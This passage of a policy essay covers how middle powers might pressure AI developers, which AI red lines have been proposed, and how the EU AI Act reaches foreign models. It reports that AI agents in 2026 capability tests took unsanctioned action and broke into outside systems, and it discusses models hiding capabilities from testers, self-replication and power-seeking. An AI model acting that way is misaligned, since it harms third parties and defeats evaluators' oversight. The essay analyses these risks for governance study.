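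Dylan interviewed former American and Dutch officials about negotiations between 2022 and 2024, in which the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop selling DUV immersion machines to China. The Dutch seemed to gain something at first. The United States imposed controls on its own toolmakers in October 2022, which one American official called a "down payment" on an agreement. After the two governments reached a deal in January 2023, the Dutch waited until June to introduce controls and then let ASML continue some shipments. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

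However, the governments had agreed most of this timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked some of ASML's licences soon after Washington complained about the shipments. None of the former American officials said that fear of Dutch retaliation had delayed their use of the foreign direct product rule. The Biden administration held off mainly because it believed in working with allies, and to a lesser extent because it worried that foreign companies would replace American parts. The Netherlands benefited more from American goodwill than from its control of ASML, and a less friendly administration might have given it even less time.

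The Dutch government was also surprised by how many machines ASML had sold to China. It had legal authority over the company but evidently wasn't watching it closely. ASML's sales records and service visits could help a government identify which factories can make advanced chips. Collecting this information would cost the Dutch much less than an embargo and be less likely to provoke retaliation.

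Goodwill is now scarcer. The US House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would give allied countries 150 days, extendable once by 90 days, to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. If a country refused, the administration would have to impose controls on its equipment directly or restrict how its companies use essential American parts. Any American content in the equipment would be grounds for control. The bill would also stop companies from servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories, even remotely. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk.

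In November, the Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Dutch MPs have since written to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten is seeking European support (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*). Reuters reports that if the bill passes, the government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the European Union (cited in Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). The bill's supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill in December. The Dutch are struggling to keep control of their own export rules, rather than using ASML to influence American AI policy.

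The Netherlands has more leverage over China, which has never received an EUV machine from ASML and has no commercial substitute. But that leverage may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had developed an EUV prototype, although ORF Middle East's *ASML bottleneck* notes that it was not yet commercially viable. China also has more reason to finish its own machine the longer other countries withhold ASML's.

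### The Nexperia dispute

A Dutch intervention in another chip company shows how quickly China can retaliate. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, inexpensive chips, many of them for cars. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government issued an order that let it block important company decisions. An Amsterdam court also restricted Wingtech's control over Nexperia's operations outside China.

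On 4 October, China banned exports of Nexperia's products. The ban hit the company hard because a plant in Dongguan, China, had handled about 70 per cent of its shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Within weeks, European carmakers warned that their production lines might stop. China later began to allow exports for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

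The court's restrictions remained in force, and Nexperia's Dutch operation stopped sending wafers to China. Wingtech's revenue fell by 94 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia*, 2026). But Nexperia's Chinese operation looked for wafers elsewhere and had resumed work at Dongguan by September. In November, Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

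The Amsterdam court imposed further restrictions that month, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech responded that the ruling had no legal effect in China, as Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports. The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are now looking for investors. Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the company, but they deny planning to divide it, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

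The Netherlands had authority over Nexperia's headquarters but not over the plant that handled most of its shipments. The Dutch intervention imposed large losses on Wingtech, but China's response hurt carmakers that had nothing to do with the dispute, and the Dutch government gave up its order while their supplies were still in doubt. ASML is less exposed to this kind of seizure because it assembles its machines in the Netherlands, but a government that used ASML as leverage would still have to expect retaliation against another industry.

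### Customers, energy, capital and talent

As customers, middle powers can also put pressure on AI companies. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that the more these countries use frontier AI, the more revenue its developers would lose by cutting them off. But the developer may not be the one who decides whether to cut them off, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026.

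A country that hosts data centres physically controls valuable chips and could threaten to cut off their electricity. But AI companies can choose among many countries with land and power, so few hosts could demand much before construction begins. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use this kind of leverage only once, because AI companies will then look for other suppliers. The same applies to critical minerals.

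Davidson suggests that middle powers could invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies once they go public, in return for guaranteed access to their products. Ordinary shares don't include that guarantee, so governments would have to negotiate it separately, and the US government could still override it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, talent and industrial data to keep a meaningful role, especially in robotics and manufacturing. But talent is difficult to use as a threat, because governments can't stop engineers from moving to California as easily as they can block exports of machines.

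### Davidson's two-stage plan

Davidson combines several of these sources of leverage in a plan for a world where American companies are likely to develop superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks). He fears that the United States would then dominate every other country economically and militarily.

The first stage is Forethought's bargain, in which allies trade help, including chips, for access to frontier AI and military technology. Companies in middle powers would get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and Davidson hopes this would be enough to keep their countries prosperous. AI has to work with factories, skilled people and trusted brands to create economic value, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, the owners of these assets could keep much of the profit. This hope is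 weaker if AI soon replaces skilled people.

Washington might break the bargain once it no longer needed its allies' chips. Davidson therefore suggests that the allies should eventually demand "kill switches", which would let them destroy American data centres if they lost access to AI. An American government seems unlikely to agree to this unless it is desperate for chips.

The second stage is a safeguard in case the first fails. If the United States seemed close to total dominance, middle powers would demand that AI development slow down and that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The second demand would in effect be a red line on AI behaviour. Davidson argues for it on the grounds that the United States could still become enormously rich and protect itself, so it would give up only the ability to conquer or control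 other countries.

Davidson recognises that the guarantee would be worthless if American officials could retrain the system, build a stronger one or destroy the data centres where it runs. To make the guarantee fully binding, the United States would have to permanently hand over military and political power to AI. Other countries would also have to verify that no group of people, with or without other AI systems, could overpower that AI, which is much harder than inspecting a training run. He therefore wants middle powers to start earlier with smaller demands, such as disclosure of the rules that AI systems in the American government follow. They would have more leverage then than after the United States had pulled further ahead.

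### The threat to turn to China

The plan relies on middle powers having an alternative if Washington refuses them access. Davidson thinks China is the only serious one, and that middle powers should be willing to sell it chips and chipmaking equipment instead. He admits this is far outside what politicians would currently consider.

The threat is useful only if Chinese AI is good enough to replace American AI. Yet Washington is most likely to ration its models in Chokepoint World, the Carnegie scenario in which Chinese models fall rapidly behind. Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in one year, equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produced, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. China could produce far more with ASML's best machines and TSMC's help, but building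 the factories would take years, too long for a middle power that had just lost access to American AI.

A middle power that threatens to supply China with chip technology may be unable to carry out the threat. ASML could hardly deliver EUV machines to China if the United States withheld their light sources. Japan and South Korea host American troops and count on them for protection, while Taiwan would be helping to arm a government that claims its territory. Britain and the Netherlands are safer from China, but they depend on the United States for defense through NATO.

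Davidson could reply that even a small chance of China obtaining EUV machines would alarm Washington enough to make it bargain. The MATCH Act shows that the alarm is real, but Congress has responded to gaps in allied export controls by trying to take export decisions away from the allies. An open threat to sell more would probably strengthen the case for that.

Allies could more believably threaten to replace the American parts in their machines, which some of Dylan's interviewees did worry about. Farrell and Newman similarly expect American power over networks to erode fastest if European allies build alternatives. But replacing something as complex as Cymer's light source would take years. The threat might restrain Washington in a long dispute over export rules, but would be of little use if superintelligence arrived first.

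## Which red lines have been proposed, and by whom?

Davidson wants middle powers to use their leverage to demand that superintelligence never help one country conquer another. Most other proposals for red lines concern dangers that every country shares, such as engineered pathogens, or ways a government could use AI against its own citizens. These proposals come from a UN agency, groups of scientists and campaigners, and have less in common than the campaigners suggest.

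### Social scoring and mass surveillance

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is the oldest of the main proposals and the only one that governments around the world have adopted. The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, approved it in November 2021. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them better or worse as a result. Under the Recommendation, humans should also make the final decision wherever the effects would be hard to reverse, and "as a rule" nobody should leave life-and-death decisions to AI.

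These use-based prohibitions are weak. States apply the Recommendation voluntarily, the paragraph on social scoring and mass surveillance defines neither term, and the phrase "as a rule" allows exceptions. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes a ban on both practices as "adopted by all 193 UNESCO member states", which makes the commitment sound firmer than it is. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that the 193 included countries known to use AI for such surveillance. The United States was not among the 193 because it had left UNESCO, which it rejoined in 2023. The European Union and some other jurisdictions have since banned forms of social scoring by law.

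### The scientists' list

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The signatories of the IDAIS statement that resulted included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had helped to start the series. They proposed five red lines:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve of this and help with it. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
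- No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

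The other red lines depend on the one against deception. If a model can recognise a test and hide what it can do, reassuring results from tests for weapons or cyberattack capabilities are very little evidence that it lacks them.

The signatories also suggested enforcing red lines by making a country's access to global markets depend on whether an international audit found that its domestic rules met shared standards. This would suit middle powers because they control a large part of the market. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the group presented its proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", though this did not commit them to anything.

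By the fifth dialogue, held in London in 2026, the emphasis had shifted from prohibitions to precautions. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and get better at testing them. According to the English text of the declaration, which Tsinghua published, some frontier systems can already perform offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. The signatories seem to have accepted that models with serious hacking skills would exist.

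### The Global Call and the Athens Roundtable

Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly met in New York. More than 200 people and 50 organisations signed at the launch, and the campaign later counted over 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese AI company Z.ai, but no national government.

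The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The Global Call offers ten examples. Six concern uses of AI:

- letting AI launch nuclear weapons;
- killing people without meaningful human control;
- social scoring and mass surveillance;
- passing an AI system off as a human being;
- making sexual images of children, or manipulating minors;
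- using superhuman persuasion to manipulate large populations.

The other four concern the systems themselves. Developers would not be allowed to release, without controls, hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, or to deploy systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. They could not build systems able to replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation, or systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them.

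The campaign does not ask signatories to endorse any particular red line. This probably made recruiting them easier, but it also means that Z.ai's signature is not evidence that the company wants a ban on mass surveillance.

As of early December 2026, governments have not reached the agreement that the campaign wanted. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body. In November the UN secretary-general asked nations to establish safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Meeting that request would still miss the campaign's deadline by most of a year.

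The Future Society also organised the Seventh Athens Roundtable, which took place in London on 4 December 2025. There, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines behind closed doors. The Future Society sorted their ideas into seven domains:

- large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety;
- loss of control;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
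- offensive cyber capabilities;
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure;
- lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation;
- human rights and justice.

Some of the proposed red lines went beyond the earlier lists. For example, AI would be allowed to recommend actions to the operators of power grids and water systems, but not to carry them out without human intervention. It would not be allowed to decide criminal sentences, and anyone whose life was materially affected by an AI-driven decision would have a way to challenge it. The participants did not fully agree on these lines, but each had notable support.

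The campaign reports that six domains "surfaced independently" at all of its workshops, including the Roundtable. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the campaign convened the workshops and presumably chose many of the guests. The appeals also share signatories. Bengio and Russell signed the Beijing statement, the Global Call and the broadest proposal, a ban on superintelligence.

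### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. More than 71,000 people have signed. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Steve Bannon also signed (Bloomberg, 2025, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*), so support in the United States crosses party lines.

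The proposal is broad because it would ban a whole kind of system, regardless of its use. Under ARTICLE 19's definition, it is a moratorium rather than a red line, because the ban could end. Russell calls it a proposal to require adequate safety measures, and says it is neither a ban nor a "moratorium in the usual sense".

Its main difficulty is deciding what counts as superintelligence. The introduction to the statement describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas the press release refers to "most" of them. A system that surpassed everyone in mathematics and programming but often misread pictures might meet the second definition and not the first. It is also impossible to test for superintelligence before building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* deals with this by also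 forbidding activities that "materially advance" towards it, a rule that is easier to enforce but would stop much more research. The draft would also let only parties to the treaty own AI chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, which would make it very hard for Taiwan and South Korea to stay out.

### Where the proposals overlap

The table compares the proposals by domain. A dash means that a proposal contains no specific prohibition there.

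| Domain | UNESCO, 2021 | IDAIS-Beijing, 2024 | Global Call, 2025 | Athens Roundtable, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | – | No substantial help in designing them | No deployment of systems that facilitate their development | No information that helps malicious actors develop them | – |
| Cyberattack | – | No system able to carry out seriously harmful attacks alone | No uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | No covert communication between models; strict limits on access to sensitive data | – |
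| Loss of control and self-replication | – | No unapproved copying or self-improvement; no power-seeking; no deception about red lines | No unauthorised replication or significant self-improvement; no system that people cannot shut down | No real-time updating of a model's own weights; no direct access to its own hardware | No superintelligence until it is safe and has public support |
| Autonomous weapons | Humans make life-and-death decisions, "as a rule" | – | No killing without meaningful human control | No selecting or attacking people without meaningful human control | – |
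| Nuclear command | Only the general rule on life-and-death decisions | – | No delegation of launch authority | No system able to trigger a launch | – |
| Surveillance | No social scoring or mass surveillance | – | No social scoring or mass surveillance | No monitoring or profiling based on political beliefs | – |
| Manipulation and children's safety | – | – | No undisclosed impersonation, mass manipulation or sexual images of children | No encouragement of self-harm; no superhuman persuasion; no models able to make sexual images of children | – |

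The list adopted by UNESCO's member governments covers surveillance and life-and-death decisions. It has no domain in common with the scientists' list, which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Global Call and the Roundtable cover all seven domains, but the same organisation helped to run both. No other proposal in the table has a specific line on nuclear command, although the American and Chinese presidents had already affirmed the principle. Limits on letting AI run critical infrastructure or decide criminal sentences come up only at the Roundtable, and power-seeking appears only in the Beijing statement.

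Proposals that address the same danger can also lead to different results. Suppose Anthropic's Mythos 5 could carry out a seriously harmful cyberattack by itself. The Beijing line would prohibit anyone from building it. Anthropic could still build it and share it with trusted defenders under the Global Call's version, which bans only uncontrolled release. The Roundtable's participants considered autonomous cyberattacks unacceptable, but the lines they discussed under that heading concern hidden communication and access to data, so Mythos might not breach them. A middle power that wants Mythos to protect its banks would therefore have good reason to support the Global Call's wording and oppose the Beijing line.

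### What became of the companies' thresholds

In 2023 and 2024, AI companies seemed to be making more progress than governments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each required, and implied that the company would pause if it could not provide them. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated.

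In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said that preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing a test did not prove that a model would help anyone make a weapon. Laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and they took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished.

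Anthropic also argued that a company which stopped alone would fall behind less careful competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept this argument and add, as Anthropic had acknowledged, that a company which must stop or pay heavily when it reaches a threshold has an incentive not to declare that it has. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they note that an escape clause had always made the promise conditional. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned several of the most demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has a separate chapter of such recommendations.

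Governments have a good reason to set the thresholds, because a rule that bound every developer would solve the problem of competition. But their evaluators would find the biology results just as ambiguous. Use-based lines are easier for a company to maintain, because it doesn't need a laboratory trial to know when a customer wants them removed. In early 2026, according to the Global Call's organisers, Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War.

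### Writing one red line as a rule

Self-replication is one of the easier dangers to define, but "no autonomous self-replication" still leaves out almost everything that a regulator would need to know. A fuller version might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

> Before connecting a general-purpose model to outside networks, offering it to customers or publishing its weights, a developer must show that the model will not start a working copy of itself, or of a similarly capable model, on a computer that the model's operator does not control. The model must not succeed in any of 3,000 test runs on an isolated network, including runs in which testers order or trick it into trying. Only a named officer of the developer may authorise an exception. If the results are inconclusive, the developer may not proceed.

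The rule counts completed copies on computers outside the operator's control. AI agents often start further copies of themselves to divide up a large task, and a ban on all copying would prohibit this ordinary work. Requiring a named officer closes a loophole in the Beijing statement and the Global Call, which both allow replication with human approval, even when the human is a criminal who tells a model to copy itself.

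A model must make zero copies of itself in 3,000 runs to pass, but passing does not prove that the risk is zero. A model that copied itself in one run in 1,000 on average, with each run independent of the others, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing. The test therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate, under the same conditions, is below about one in 1,000. If customers ran a million sessions a day under equally hostile conditions, a rate of one in 1,000 could mean 1,000 copies a day. Most sessions would be far less hostile than the tests, but attackers would keep searching for an instruction that worked. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues for this reason that statistical error bounds are not enough, and that a system must behave safely in response to essentially all human inputs. Regulators could add a margin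 of safety by also counting earlier steps, such as stealing a password or renting a server without permission.

The rule takes effect before the developer connects the model to outside networks because testing itself can be dangerous. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. Open-weight models would need a stricter test, run without safeguards, because users may remove those safeguards. Many capable open models might fail, including some that middle powers would like to keep in reserve.

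The burden of proof falls on the developer, as the Beijing signatories also wanted. The same article compares this with nuclear power, where an operator has to prove that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting the plant. It concedes that the developers of many current language models "probably" could not prove that their systems will stay within a red line. Requiring such proof would keep most frontier models off the market, and few governments that want access to them would vote for that. A regulator who accepted 3,000 clean runs instead would allow the models and tolerate some risk. Negotiators would have to choose between these standards, and that choice would matter more than how they define a copy.

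The rule leaves out self-improvement, which the Beijing statement and the Global Call both group with replication. Participants at the Roundtable said that developers already use AI to train and improve AI, so any limit would look arbitrary. Anthropic's current threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. This threshold is quantitative, but it would be very hard to measure before a release.

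### Objections

Critics often complain that red lines are too vague to enforce. At the Roundtable, participants doubted that anyone could define "material" manipulation or prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm. Several replied that if regulators waited for the quantifiable evidence that companies demand, they might never act. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests that even power-seeking could be defined, for example as an action that leaves a system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". But that definition might also cover an agent that installs a useful program. Domestic courts can work with such wording because they settle doubtful cases one at a time. Vague wording would be a more serious problem in a treaty between the United States and China, because each would interpret it in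 its own favour.

Some of the lines may also be too late. States already use AI for mass surveillance, and The Future Society notes that reports of AI-generated sexual images of children increased sharply in 2025. Governments can still prohibit these uses, as they regularly ban things people are already doing. States had large stocks of chemical weapons when they banned them, and have since destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes. Being late is a bigger problem for a ban on a capability, because once people have downloaded a model that can carry out cyberattacks, no inspector can find and destroy every copy. Governments can still restrict the release of stronger models, as the Global Call's wording on cyberattacks would.

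Critics may also fear that a short list makes everything missing from it look acceptable. The Beijing signatories called their list "non-exhaustive", and the World Economic Forum says the same of behavioural red lines in general. A treaty could address the legal concern by stating that it permits nothing other laws forbid, but officials with limited time and money would probably still concentrate on the dangers it named.

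A short list of red lines is most likely to leave out human rights. Mass surveillance is among the Global Call's examples but not among the six domains that its organisers say came up at every workshop, and the Beijing statement omits it. Defenders of a short list can reply that engineered pathogens also threaten the right to life, and that rival governments are more likely to agree on them. This is probably true, because a government that monitors dissidents loses little by banning AI-designed pathogens but would have to change its own conduct to accept a ban on political surveillance. Putting both bans in one treaty would risk losing either that government's signature or the surveillance clause. Participants at the Roundtable suggested separate routes: several wanted to extend the existing weapons conventions to AI, while the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, seemed a promising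 champion for the right to challenge AI-driven decisions.

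## Can middle powers' laws bind AI built abroad, and do they draw the same lines?

A middle power can regulate any AI model that a company offers to its residents, wherever the company trained it, without needing a treaty. The AI laws of the European Union and South Korea apply to foreign companies that serve their markets. But a developer in California may obey such a law only in the market it covers. A red line shared by many countries would also require their laws to forbid roughly the same things.

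### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and is phasing it in. As Fudan University notes, the prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. The original Article 5 prohibits eight practices, including the untargeted scraping of faces. The other seven are, in outline:

- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm;
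- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause such harm;
- social scoring that leads to unfair treatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone;
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons;
- inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data;
- identifying people in public places in real time for the police, with exceptions such as searches for missing people.

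All eight prohibit particular uses of AI, so a company may still build a system capable of them. Violations carry the Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5 does not cover models that could help someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid. The EU addresses those dangers through duties on developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also test it against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Commission guidance names four systemic risks, according to The Next Web: AI-enabled biological attacks, loss of control, offensive hacking and large-scale manipulation.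 A developer may release a model that poses these risks if it reduces them enough, so these are conditional limits rather than strict red lines.

A voluntary Code of Practice turns the Act's duties into specific steps. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Code's transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. Signatories promise not to proceed with a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each company sets its own definition of acceptable risk. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

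The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from developers, commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and impose fines, as Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or recall a model.

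In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The best-known change delays the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Parliament had proposed 2 December 2027 as the new date for most of them, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026). eTrade for all puts the delay at 16 months, which fits that date, and considers it a sign that the EU's regulatory capacity lags behind its ambitions.

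The amendment kept the timetable for general-purpose models but weakened the Code of Practice. Schwab and colleagues report that the Commission lost its power to give a code "general validity" across the EU, so the most detailed safety rules for models bind only the companies that sign them. However, some providers must now report serious incidents directly to the AI Office rather than through national authorities.

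### Bradford's conditions

EU law covers models offered in the EU, but companies sometimes apply EU rules to their products worldwide because this is cheaper than running two systems. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* calls it the de facto effect, to distinguish it from the de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. Bradford gives five conditions for companies to do this, and AI meets some better than others.

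For a law to bind AI built abroad, the market it covers must be so large that companies would rather comply than leave. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) puts the EU market at 450 million consumers. Few developers would want to give up that market, although one that is short of chips could sell the same computing power to customers elsewhere.

The regulator needs the capacity to enforce its rules. The AI Office now has the legal powers, but Iradukunda (2025), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, considers it under-resourced. Christoph adds that qualified outside evaluators are scarce.

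Strict rules also depend on political support, which was there in 2024 but has since declined. The European Parliament voted 569 to 45 to adopt its position on simplifying the Act, including the delay.

The rules must apply to something that companies cannot easily move, which Bradford calls an inelastic target. Consumers are one example, because a company cannot avoid EU rules by moving its headquarters if its customers stay in Europe. Regulating through consumers works for models on sale, but much less well for training and testing, which a developer can do in California before offering the model to anyone in Europe.

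The last condition is non-divisibility, which means that a company must find it impractical or too expensive to make one version for Europe and another for everywhere else. Writers on AI disagree about this condition more than the others.

### One model, two sets of paperwork

In an April 2026 essay that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Christoph argued that AI compliance can be split by market in a way that data protection could not. To comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies rebuilt the systems in which they stored personal data and recorded people's consent, and then had no economic reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. An AI developer can instead sell the same model everywhere and vary only the documents, giving European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and other customers whatever their own law requires. Running two tiers is cheap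 because the developer has already paid to build the model.

Iradukunda reached the opposite conclusion about the Code of Practice in a 2025 essay for the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety. Iradukunda thinks companies that sign the Code are likely to treat it as a global baseline, because its safety measures apply to the model itself rather than to products built on it, and customising a model for each market is expensive. Christoph partly agrees. He makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing risks may eventually mean changing the model, but thinks the EU must specify its requirements early enough to influence how developers build it.

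The dispute is easier to settle for particular measures than for the Code as a whole. Protection against theft is hard to limit to one country, because a thief who steals a model's weights in one country can use them in any other. Training a model to refuse certain requests also affects it wherever it is used. But many safeguards are filters that a company adds around a model, so a developer can offer several levels of protection without training several models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A developer could in principle vary the protection by country, but this is not always practical, since Anthropic could not check users' nationality in June.

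The same reasoning applies to bans. A company can stop selling emotion-recognition software to European employers and keep selling it elsewhere, so it can easily limit its compliance with a ban on uses to one market. This would be much harder with a ban on models that can help make a biological weapon, because the developer might have to train a second model without the dangerous knowledge. The EU's bans are on uses, so they are the kind that markets are least likely to spread to other countries.

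Christoph advises relying less on prohibitions and making EU paperwork useful enough that companies choose it everywhere. He wants the AI Office to require a standard summary of each evaluation, listing the model version, the evaluators' access, how they tried to draw out dangerous abilities, their statistical methods and the hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evidence was good enough without repeating the tests. If the EU accepts reports in any format, each country will design its own template and a developer may have to prepare five different packages. A standard summary would spread information about models, which is useful for setting thresholds, but would not by itself stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

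### Few governments have copied the Act

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively expected parts of the draft EU Act to spread both through companies and through other countries' laws. Its influence on other countries' laws has been modest. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identifies Peru as the clearest imitator and finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Brazil's bill has been before the legislature for more than three years, and a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect economy-wide AI legislation. Two Chilean experts expected their country's bill to go no further in its present form. One of them said that the bill was closely modelled on the EU Act and that universities, companies and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings.

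In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) argues that "experimentalist governance", in which governments share broad aims, try out their own rules and learn from each other's results, describes the Act's influence better than the "Brussels effect" does. The evidence supports him so far. Other countries have borrowed the EU's idea of stricter rules for high-risk uses, but none of those sampled by Schwab and colleagues has adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Switzerland has almost no rules of its own for these models, which an expert reviewer attributed to its reliance on the EU Act's reach beyond EU borders.

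### The first enforcement test

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during capability tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms among the victims. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web that "we got lucky this time" with Hugging Face, and called the episode a warning about two of the EU's four systemic risks.

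The Commission responded cautiously. An official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, and an association of small technology companies complained of Europe's "silence". Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was looking into both companies by October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations that could begin that month. Two days later, Stanciuc wrote that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions.

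It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think the Act exempts it as research on a model before it goes on the market. If they are right, the EU can regulate the model that Europeans buy but not the experiment in which an unreleased version attacks someone's computers.

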